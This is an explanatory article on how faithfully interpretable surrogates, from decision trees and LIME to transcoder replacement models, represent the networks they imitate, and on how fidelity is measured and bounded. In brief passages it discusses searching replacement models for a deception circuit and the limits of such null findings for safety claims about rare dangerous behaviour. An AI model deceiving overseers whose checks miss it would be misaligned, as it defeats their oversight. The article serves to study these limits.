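# How far an interpretable surrogate can be trusted to speak for the neural network it replaces

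## What is an interpretable surrogate, and why study one instead of the model?

An interpretable surrogate is a simple, readable model that researchers build to imitate a neural network too complicated to read. They study the surrogate and apply what they learn to the network. The practice dates back to at least 1995, when Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published TREPAN, a method that extracts a decision tree from a trained network. The same idea now underlies much of the research on how large language models work, although there the surrogate can have millions of parts.

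### Why a trained network is hard to read

The designers of a network choose its architecture and training procedure, but nobody writes down the rules it ends up following. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Anyone with access can print every weight and record every activation (a number that one of the network's units produces while processing an input), but these numbers aren't labeled with what they mean.

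*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes how single units, or neurons, often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. Some neurons do stand for one thing, but this property, called polysemanticity, limits how much one can learn by studying a network neuron by neuron. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept across many of them. For large language models this remains a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

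The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that in high-stakes settings people should train a readable model in the first place whenever possible. Surrogates are for the remaining cases, where the complicated model predicts better than any readable one.

### Fitting *g* to *f*

Call the original network *f* and the surrogate *g*. Given an input *x*, the network returns *f*(*x*), which might be a diagnosis, a price or a guess at the next word. The surrogate comes from some class *G* of readable models, such as small decision trees. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, give the general recipe, which in this notation is

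$$\min_{g \in G} \; L(g, f) + \lambda R(g).$$

The first term, *L*, measures how far the outputs of *g* are from those of *f*. The second term, *R*, grows with the complexity of *g*, which for a decision tree could be the number of leaves. The weight λ sets how closely *g* must match *f* and how much of that match can be given up to make *g* simpler.

The true labels appear nowhere in this formula. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) sets out the usual procedure, which is to run the network on a collection of inputs and train *g* on the pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)). If the network classifies a benign tumour as malignant, the surrogate should too, and a correct diagnosis from it counts as an error. The philosopher Páez writes in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that the target of a scientific model is some phenomenon in the world, while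 the target of a surrogate is another model.

So how well a surrogate imitates the network is separate from how often it is right, and the two can differ on real data. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) describes a network trained on 97 prostate cancer cases. The network had an F1 score of 0.723 against the true labels. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. A decision tree extracted from the network scored 0.842 against the network's own predictions, so it copied the network better than the network predicted the disease.

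A surrogate can also match a network closely and still be less accurate than the network. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate had an agreement score of 0.92 with a network that predicts medical insurance costs, but it predicted the actual costs less well than the network did. The linear model failed to copy some of what made the network accurate.

### Surrogates that treat the network as a black box

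A global surrogate imitates *f* over the whole input space. The tree for prostate cancer is a global surrogate made up of yes-or-no questions about a patient's measurements, and a reader can follow any patient from the first question to the prediction. A sparse linear model is simpler still. It adds up a few weighted inputs and ignores the rest. A surrogate for an insurance network, for example, might add a fixed amount per year of age and a surcharge for smokers. Such a model is easy to read, but *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) notes that it may miss non-linear relationships in the original. If the network raises the price steeply only for smokers over fifty, a single weight on age can't represent that increase.

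A local surrogate imitates *f* only around one input. The best-known method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), generates many variations of that input, runs *f* on each, and fits a simple model to the results. In an example from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a black box predicts that a customer will default on a payment with probability 1, and the LIME surrogate for that customer returns 0.99. If the surrogate is linear, its weights show which facts about the customer pushed the prediction up or down.

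A surrogate can imitate a model more easily over a narrower region. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) illustrates why with the boundary between a classifier's two answers. The whole boundary may twist too much for a straight line to follow, but a short enough stretch of it is nearly straight. However, a surrogate fitted around one customer gives no grounds for conclusions about a very different customer.

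### Circuits

Trees and local linear models need only the network's inputs and outputs. Researchers who study language models often want a surrogate that also describes what happens inside the network. Most language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each position. Both parts add their results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

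A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out one behaviour. Barez and colleagues use the induction circuit as their example. Given the text A B C A B, a model that has picked up the pattern should continue with C. In a small two-layer transformer, two attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) work together to predict C. The first head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. The second head, working from the latest B, finds that position and raises the probability of the token there, which is C.

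Researchers check such a claim by ablation. They replace a component's signal with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and see what changes. If ablating the two heads ruins the behaviour, the circuit is necessary for it. If the behaviour survives when they ablate everything else, the circuit is sufficient. The network left in this second test is the surrogate *g*. It consists of the original's own parts and is simpler because it has fewer of them.

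### Replacement models

A circuit of this kind can still be hard to read, because its nodes may be entire MLPs, each of which does many unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders were an attempt to find better units. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations *h* at one place in the network and converts them into a much longer list *z*, in which almost every entry is zero. It then rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* from the few entries that are not. Training minimises

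$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where the second term, the sum of the absolute values in *z*, keeps most entries at zero. Each entry of *z* is called a feature, and many features turn out to track something a person can name.

A sparse autoencoder describes a state of the network, however, and leaves out how one state leads to the next. To explain why a feature after an MLP became active, one has to go back through the MLP itself and its thousands of neurons. Transcoders get around this. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train a wide, sparse network on the MLP's input *x* to predict the MLP's output, with the loss

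$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1.$$

This is the same surrogate recipe, with a single layer in place of *f* and the activity of the features as the measure of complexity. One feature in their transcoder for GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, responds most to fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so it seems to detect mainly Polish surnames. The researchers also examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 random sparse autoencoder features from another model, without knowing which method had produced each one. They found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the sparse autoencoder features.

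With a transcoder for every layer, one can swap all of them in for the MLPs and run the result as a model in its own right. This is a replacement model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, built theirs from a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take their input at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over the features of every layer up to it:

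$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}.$$

Here *a* holds the feature activations at a layer, and *W* holds the directions in which the features write. The explanation is easier to read because a feature that matters across ten layers can appear once instead of ten times. The largest version, for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features.

For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement model picked the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded easy prompts by keeping only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, but the gap is still large. It arises partly because errors compound. Each layer of the replacement model works on the slightly wrong output of the layers below, which is unlike anything in the transcoder's training data.

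To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and certain scaling factors at their original values on that prompt, and add back the transcoder's error at each layer. The outputs then match the original model's exactly by construction, so the match is no evidence that the features have captured the computation. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. In that respect, the model is more like LIME than like a global tree.

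The end result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing the output. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the word's first letter, and these feed a feature that promotes "DAG". The word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the method holds fixed and so cannot explain.

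Other groups have since adopted the technique. For example, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that handles both images and text. The graphs are only relatively readable, though. Even after researchers prune the minor influences, one graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the output of such tools as still complex.

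### What people infer from a surrogate

An explanation read from the surrogate *g* applies to the original network only as far as *g* is faithful to it. If a bank's surrogate tree refuses applicants with short credit histories, the bank's network may not do the same. People who build surrogates know this, but it is easy to forget when looking at a clear diagram. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) states that a surrogate "is distinct from the actual black-box model", and Ameisen and colleagues warn that their replacement model "may use different mechanisms" from the original. According to Vidal and Ferry, Rudin objects that an approximate surrogate adds further opacity and possible error to a system that was already opaque.

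How faithful *g* must be depends on what one wants to conclude about *f*. People draw three kinds of conclusions, each requiring more evidence than the last.

The most modest use of a surrogate is to predict what *f* will output. A loan officer who wants to know whether the network will turn down the next applicant needs the tree to agree with the network on similar applicants, even if it reaches its answers differently. Fidelity scores measure this agreement.

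Explaining why the network refused the applicant does require mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that *g* and *f* reach their outputs by the same internal steps. Agreement on ordinary inputs cannot establish this. Suppose that income and postcode are correlated in the bank's data, and that the network uses income while the tree uses postcode. The two will agree on nearly everyone, but a refused applicant who relied on the tree would move house when a higher salary would have helped. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) sets a more demanding standard for replacement models, which is that disturbing the replacement should have the same effect as disturbing the original.

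The most ambitious conclusion is that *f* will never do a certain thing. Safety arguments often need a claim of this form, which covers every input, including those nobody has thought to try. Barez and colleagues consider researchers who search a replacement model for a circuit that produces deception and find none. This does not yet show that the original lacks one, because the original may compute the same outputs differently, and the approximation may have left the circuit out. Evidence that was ample for predicting the next output is much weaker support for a claim about every input, since a single input on which *f* misbehaves and *g* does not would make the claim false.

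## How is agreement between a surrogate and the original measured?

Fidelity always refers to a particular score on particular inputs. The simplest scores compare only the outputs of the surrogate *g* and the original network *f*, while others compare the two layer by layer. Every score misses some differences, and the choice of score can decide which of two surrogates looks better.

### Agreement rate and rare answers

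For classifiers, Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, define surrogate fidelity as the share of inputs on which the two models give the same answer:

$$A(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = g(x_i)].$$

The agreement score is a sum over inputs, adding 1 when the surrogate and the original give the same answer and 0 when they don't. A separate score, performance degradation, compares how often each model is right. It can be zero even when the models disagree. If two yes-or-no classifiers are each right on 90% of inputs but make their mistakes on different ones, they are equally accurate but disagree on 20% of inputs.

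The agreement rate gives every input the same weight, so common outputs dominate it. Suppose a bank's network checks 1,000 payments for fraud and flags 50 of them. A surrogate that never flags a payment agrees with the network 95% of the time, but nobody could learn from it what makes the network flag a payment.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

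$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each model's "yes" and "no" outputs were shuffled at random among the cases. For the surrogate that always outputs "no", *p*ₑ is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. This equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Agreement on the 50 payments that the network flags is also 0.

Now suppose a surrogate flags 50 payments, 30 of which the network also flags. It disagrees with the network on 40 payments, so its agreement rate is 96%, only one point higher than before. But kappa rises from 0 to about 0.58, and agreement on the flagged payments rises from 0 to 60%.

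A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists per-class fidelity as an option for imbalanced data. Per-class fidelity groups the inputs by either the network's answers or the true labels. In the fraud example, the first grouping shows how many of the network's alarms the surrogate reproduces. The second shows how well the surrogate copies the network on payments that were actually fraudulent. For local surrogates such as LIME, researchers compute the same kinds of scores on inputs close to the one being explained.

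### R², and why fidelity differs from accuracy

When a network outputs a number, exact matches are rare, and the question is how far apart the two outputs are. Jackson Eshbaugh's *Faithful to What?* uses the coefficient of determination, computed against the network's outputs instead of the true values:

$$R^2(f,g) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}.$$

A perfect copy scores 1. A surrogate that always returns the network's average output scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. When *g* is the best linear approximation of the network, Eshbaugh calls this score the linearity score, λ(*f*), because it measures how much of the network's behaviour a linear formula can reproduce.

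As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy samples of *y* = *x* sin *x*, with *x* between −4 and 4. The network had an R² of 0.98 against the true values, but its linearity score was −0.01. The curve is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat and explains none of its variation.

In the medical insurance experiment, the linearity score was 0.92, but the surrogate had an R² of only 0.67 against the actual costs, compared with 0.87 for the network. An ordinary linear regression that Eshbaugh trained directly on the costs reached 0.78. Both the surrogate and the regression are linear models of the same inputs, but the surrogate, which imitated the network, predicted the costs less accurately than the regression.

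A rough calculation shows how a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 can have an R² of only 0.67 against the actual costs. If errors are measured in standard deviations of those costs, the network's R² of 0.87 corresponds to a typical error of √0.13, or 0.36. If the network's predictions vary about as much as the costs do, the surrogate typically differs from the network by √0.08, or 0.28. If these two errors were uncorrelated, their squares would add, and the surrogate's R² would be 0.79. If they were perfectly correlated, the errors themselves would add to 0.64, and R² would fall to 0.59. The actual 0.67 is between the two, which suggests that the surrogate's departures from the network tended to increase the network's own errors.

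Fidelity and accuracy can also change independently when the inputs change. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices, using only homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution. Within that range, λ(*f*) was about 0.65, and the surrogate's root mean squared error against true prices was 0.199 higher than the network's. For the top 10% of incomes, λ(*f*) was still about 0.65, but the surrogate's error was 0.086 lower than the network's. The network's error had risen from 0.519 to 0.927, which λ(*f*) did not reflect because it is calculated without true prices. At the bottom of the income range, λ(*f*) fell to 0.289, although the network's error barely changed.

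R² doesn't show how the surrogate's errors are distributed. A score of 0.92 may come from small errors on every customer or large errors on a few. R² also depends on how varied the test inputs are, because its formula divides the surrogate's mean squared error by the variance of the network's outputs. Adding some very low-cost and very high-cost customers to the test set can raise R² even if the surrogate's errors stay the same size.

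### Comparing probabilities

A language model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Top-1 match is the agreement rate for the most likely token, and it ignores how confident either model is. KL divergence compares the whole distributions. If *p* is the original's distribution and *q* the surrogate's, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

The KL divergence between the original's and the surrogate's token distributions is zero when they are identical and has no upper limit. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the original gives them 51% and 49%, and the surrogate 49% and 51%, the top tokens differ, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If the original gives 99% and 1%, and the surrogate 51% and 49%, the top tokens match, but the KL divergence is 0.62.

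KL divergence also depends on which model comes first. Suppose the original comes first and gives some token a probability of 1%, while the surrogate gives it one in a million. The divergence is then 0.082. If the two probabilities are swapped, it is 0.010. With the original first, the divergence is therefore higher when the surrogate leaves out something the original does than when it adds something the original doesn't do.

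Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their average, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m).$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.003 in both of the cases above. Munoz and colleagues, who use it to compare distributions of feature importance, find it easier to interpret than KL divergence because it is symmetric and stays between 0 and 1 (with logarithms in base 2). The drawback of the upper limit is that Jensen-Shannon divergence can stay tiny when the surrogate gives a probability of zero to a token that the original occasionally produces, whereas KL divergence is infinite.

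### What the 50% match measures

Many next tokens are easy to guess, so a raw match rate can look good for a model that has copied very little. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) added transcoders to a base model so that it would imitate R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with further training in reasoning. As a baseline, the unadapted base model picked the same top token as its target 60.8% of the time across 5 million tokens.

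The 50% match that Ameisen and colleagues report for the 18-layer model avoids this problem because they kept only prompts that the original answered correctly without assigning the answer too high a probability. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar filter when evaluating transcoders. It also requires the next token to make up less than one in 10,000 tokens of the pretraining text and to appear nowhere earlier in the prompt.

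Because of the filter, a surrogate can't reach 50% just by finishing stock phrases. But the filter also removes every prompt the original gets wrong, so the 50% figure doesn't measure whether the surrogate reproduces the original's mistakes.

### How errors build up across layers

Replacing a small part of a model does little harm. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), replacing a single weight matrix in layer 8 of GPT-2 with a transcoder raised the model's cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability, by only about 0.0005 for one transcoder size and 0.001 for the other. When transcoders replace every MLP at once, their errors interact.

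To see how, let *h* be the residual stream entering layer ℓ of the original, and let *F* be what the layer adds to it, so that the next layer receives *h* + *F*(*h*). In the replacement model, the layer receives a slightly different stream *ĥ* and adds *T*(*ĥ*). Writing *e* for the difference *ĥ* − *h*, the error going into the next layer is

$$e_{\ell+1} = e_\ell + \big[F_\ell(\hat h_\ell) - F_\ell(h_\ell)\big] + \big[T_\ell(\hat h_\ell) - F_\ell(\hat h_\ell)\big].$$

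The first term is the error from the layers below. The first bracket is the change the wrong input would cause even in the original layer, and it can shrink or enlarge the error. The second bracket is the replacement's own error, which training made small only for the original's activations *h*, not for *ĥ*. Attention can increase the error further. Ameisen and colleagues let attention run as usual in the 50% test, so wrong activations could also change where the model attended.

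*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes three test protocols that help separate these effects. In the single-layer protocol, researchers replace one MLP at a time with a transcoder. In the clean-input protocol, they replace all the MLPs but give each transcoder the original model's activations. In the error-propagating protocol, each transcoder receives whatever the earlier replacements have produced. An exact copy of every MLP would do about equally well under all three. A surrogate that does well only on clean inputs needs the original running beside it. A KL divergence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which protocol produced it. The 50% figure comes from an error-propagating test, the hardest of the three.

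*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* reports that KL divergence was always lower when only some layers were replaced than when all were. It concludes that internal errors did not accumulate beyond what the final output already showed.

### Adding the errors back

The local replacement model avoids this build-up of error by adding back each transcoder's error on the prompt, ε = *y* − *ŷ*, where *y* is the MLP's true output and *ŷ* is the transcoder's reconstruction of it. The sum *ŷ* + ε is *y* by definition, so every layer receives the correct input. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) does the same for part of FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator.

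The match would be just as exact with a useless transcoder. If a transcoder returned zero for every input, ε would equal the MLP's entire output, and the local replacement model would still reproduce every probability. The error terms, which are unlabelled numbers copied from the original, would then supply all of the MLP output. Judging the surrogate therefore requires measuring how much of the result comes from features and how much from error terms.

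Sometimes the error terms account for nearly everything. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling and capitalisation of a request for malware, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal but could not trace them back to the request.

The error terms are also constants recorded on one prompt. They stop being correct when someone changes the prompt or alters a feature, so researchers test mechanisms by intervening on both models.

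Some of the highest match rates in the literature come from *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studied how four Qwen-3 models store, update and retrieve facts for an AI agent. The replacement models gave the same top token as the originals on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts, with an average KL divergence below 0.003. The paper's description of the test does not specify whether it included the error terms, which would have guaranteed a near-perfect match.

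The prompts were also narrow. Each ended partway through a fixed template, and in one of the three tasks the model only had to choose among the commands ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE. Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and removed the easy cases. The difference between 98% and 50% therefore doesn't measure how much transcoders improved between 2025 and 2026.

Mao and colleagues found no circuit for extracting facts in the smallest model, and they also argue that the 98.7% match rules out a poor transcoder as the reason. This inference would be weak even if they had left out the error terms, because a transcoder can preserve the top token while missing some of the features that help produce it.

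### Fraction of variance unexplained

Researchers can also score each layer on its own. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) at layer ℓ is

$$\mathrm{FVU}^\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y^\ell - \hat y^\ell\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y^\ell - \bar y^\ell\|^2},$$

where *ȳ* is the layer's average output. This is one minus R², extended from single numbers to lists of numbers. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and one that always returns the average scores 1. The division puts layers on a common scale, which they need because, as Mazur and colleagues note for FLUX, the size of MLP outputs can vary by an order of magnitude from block to block.

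Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for their largest transcoder on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the one on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Open replacement models from 2026 have similar or somewhat higher error. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports that these transcoders explain about 70% to 80% of the variance in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 20% to 30%. Zhuo and colleagues reached 27.07% on Qwen3-8B-Base in November 2026.

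FVU falls slowly as transcoders get larger. In experiments by Zhuo and colleagues, doubling the number of features per layer cut FVU by about 11%. If that trend continued beyond the sizes they tested, halving FVU would take about 76 times as many features.

FVU also varies widely between layers, which the average doesn't show. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed the same number of active features in every layer, FVU was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. A circuit that runs through the middle of the model would therefore be much less certain than one would expect from the overall FVU of 27.64%. Zhuo and colleagues also left out tokens with unusually large activations in training and evaluation. Almost all of these were the first token of a text, so the score doesn't cover what the transcoder does there.

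### The replacement score

The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output in an attribution graph passes only through readable nodes, whereas FVU describes the transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the replacement score, and Zhuo and colleagues define it in full.

The graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the output and the reconstruction errors. One takes the absolute strength of every connection and rescales these numbers so that the connections into each node add up to 1. If *Â* is the resulting matrix, the total influence of one node on another, over paths of every length, is an entry of

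$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I.$$

Tokens and error nodes have no inputs of their own, so every path to the output *t* must start at one or the other. The influence on the output therefore splits into two parts that add up to 1:

$$\sum_{e \,\in\, \text{tokens}} B_{t,e} + \sum_{r \,\in\, \text{errors}} B_{t,r} = 1.$$

The first sum is the replacement score. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 70% of its input from a token and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

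A second score, completeness, measures each step separately. It is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that influence the output more. In the example it lies between 0.7 and 0.8. The two scores differ more over longer chains. With ten steps in a row, each 90% free of error, completeness is 0.9 but the replacement score is about 0.35.

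Shorter paths therefore raise the replacement score. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", Ameisen and colleagues compared a graph from a cross-layer transcoder with one from ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer. Completeness was nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.78, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. The cross-layer transcoder's features write to many layers at once, which allows shorter paths with fewer places for error to enter. Some of this advantage may be misleading, since the original network could be computing through the longer path.

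The score also depends on how many features are active. Zhuo and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which features of a cross-layer transcoder may be active, and scored their graphs on the same 100 prompts:

| Selection method | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
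| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

JumpReLU has the worst FVU but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid the error nodes. In the extreme case, a graph that includes every neuron of the original MLPs has a replacement score of 1 and is unreadable. Replacement scores are therefore comparable only between graphs that are about equally sparse. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95 for their smaller models, but these scores alone don't show that their transcoders are better than the ones in the table.

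Researchers usually compute these scores on the full graph and then read a pruned one. Counting the removed nodes as error lowers the scores. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues got a completeness of 0.87 when they kept 236 nodes. Their default setting kept 55 nodes, which made the graph far easier to read but lowered completeness to 0.70.

### Surrogates that win on one score and lose on another

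The replacement score is computed from a graph in which attention is fixed and the error terms are present, so despite its name, it does not measure what happens when the replacement model runs on its own. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, by Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski, therefore groups it with FVU as a measure of reconstruction. Shabalin and Piotrowski use "replacement" for how well the whole model's predictions are preserved, which they measure by KL divergence and top-1 match.

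The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not later layers use the information. Suppose an MLP outputs two unrelated numbers, with variances of 1 and 9, and later layers read only the first. A surrogate that gets the second number right and always returns the average for the first has an FVU of 0.1 but loses everything that affects the network's output. A surrogate that does the reverse has an FVU of 0.9 but reproduces the network's output perfectly.

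Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar reversal in real models. Instead of transcoders, they used the original's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones in each MLP (they suggest about 50) and setting the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, this initially gave a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1, which is worse than always returning the average. They then trained a linear correction for each layer, which multiplies the output of the remaining neurons by a matrix. With the correction, KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, but FVU remained substantially higher than theirs. The same pattern appeared in other models.

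Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried more elaborate corrections, including one that adds a direct connection from the layer's input. These improved FVU but left KL divergence about the same. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn helps reconstruct a layer's output but doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

The comparison was not quite even, because the corrections were trained on KL divergence as well as FVU, whereas transcoders are normally trained to reconstruct their own layer. Some of the neurons' lead may therefore come from the training objective. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raises the same concern about its own method, which also trains on the model's final output and beats ordinary transcoders. To control for this, its researchers retrained the transcoders on KL divergence too. The neurons' result still shows that one surrogate can have better KL divergence than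 another but worse FVU.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* tests the effect of removing the bridging loss, one part of its training objective. Without it, the model's internal states stayed close to the target's, but KL divergence rose substantially when only some of the layers were replaced. Reconstruction error alone would not have revealed this damage.

Shabalin and Piotrowski prioritise KL divergence because they think a replacement model should be able to explain the original's behaviour by itself. That is reasonable when the aim is to predict outputs. But a good KL divergence is not enough to support a claim about what a particular layer computes, because the surrogate's errors at that layer may have no effect on later layers or be corrected by them. Training directly for the graph-based replacement score has not worked so far. Draye and colleagues tried it and got unstable,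 noisy results, so reconstruction error remains the usual training target, even for people who care about something else.

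## What does a high average score say about rare behaviour?

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the original network on 99.9% of a large test set that nobody used to fit or choose the surrogate. If later inputs come from the same distribution, the two will agree on about 99.9% of those too. That is good enough for predicting ordinary outputs. But safety claims usually concern things the network does rarely, and these may all fall in the 0.1% of cases where the two disagree.

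### From agreement to a bound on harm

Suppose a bank reads its surrogate tree *g* and finds that every path for applicants without income ends in a refusal. The bank wants to know how often its network *f* approves such applicants, which it counts as harmful. Whenever *f* is harmful, either *g* gives the same output, in which case *g* is harmful too, or the two disagree. Therefore

$$\Pr[f \text{ harmful}] \le \Pr[g \text{ harmful}] + \Pr[f \neq g].$$

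This is an example of the union bound, which is the rule that the probability of at least one of two events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. For the bank, the first term on the right is zero, so if the true disagreement rate is 0.1%, the network makes at most 1,000 harmful approvals per million applications.

The bound holds only if the same definition of "harmful" applies to both models and depends on nothing but the input and output. Approving someone without income can be defined as harmful in this way, but refusing someone for a discriminatory reason can't, because the two models can refuse the same person for different reasons.

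Agreement must also cover everything the definition of harm takes into account. Top-1 match compares single tokens, but a language model's answer can be harmful as a whole. If the surrogate matches 99.99% of the original's tokens, the union bound still allows a mismatch in up to 5% of 500-token answers. For models that sample their outputs, the average total variation distance must replace the disagreement rate. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of outputs.

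The bound is often loose because it counts disagreements in which the original network, *f*, does nothing harmful. The surrogate, *g*, can be falsely reassuring only when *f* is harmful and *g* is not.

### The rule of three

A test gives only an estimate of the disagreement rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no disagreement in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

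$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the surrogate agrees with the network on all *n* samples, the 95% upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate is about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three. After 10,000 samples without a disagreement, the bound is 0.03%, which still allows 300 disagreements per million uses. A bound of one in a million requires about 3 million samples without a disagreement. A single disagreement among them would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

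Ten thousand near-copies of one prompt provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent samples. Choosing a surrogate by its score on the same test also weakens the evidence. If a team tries 20 surrogates and keeps one with a clean score, a bound that accounts for this selection is about 6/*n*.

The surrogate often adds little to this calculation, because every comparison requires running the original, and one could inspect the original's outputs directly. If *g* is never harmful and *f* agrees with it on all 10,000 inputs, then *f* was never harmful on them either, and the rule of three gives the same bound without *g*. The surrogate saves work mainly when judging harm takes much more effort than comparing outputs, for example because a doctor has to do it. It also helps if someone proposes a new definition of harm after the test, since they can check the surrogate against it and reuse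 the old disagreement rate.

### How a surrogate can miss every case

Suppose the original network does something dangerous on one input in 10,000. A surrogate that never does this, but otherwise copies the network perfectly, agrees with it 99.99% of the time. A test of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no dangerous case, and the surrogate would then score 100%.

Per-class fidelity is more useful. In this case, it is the share of the original network's dangerous outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The rule of three still applies, but *n* counts only the dangerous cases, so showing that the surrogate misses at most 5% of them takes about 60 dangerous cases without a miss. Finding 60 takes about 600,000 ordinary inputs if one in 10,000 produces a dangerous output, and about 60 billion if one in a billion does.

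Developers can find dangerous cases faster by searching for them, but the cases they find may not be typical of the rest. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school maths problems and took a majority vote over each model's repeated answers. In three examples, each with a different model, a single value of one variable accounted for 81% to 86% of the failures. On a juggling problem, gpt-oss-20b-low failed mainly when 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. A surrogate that handled this fraction correctly would miss about 82% of the model's failures on that problem, and a test set of failures that didn't include the fraction wouldn't reveal the mismatch.

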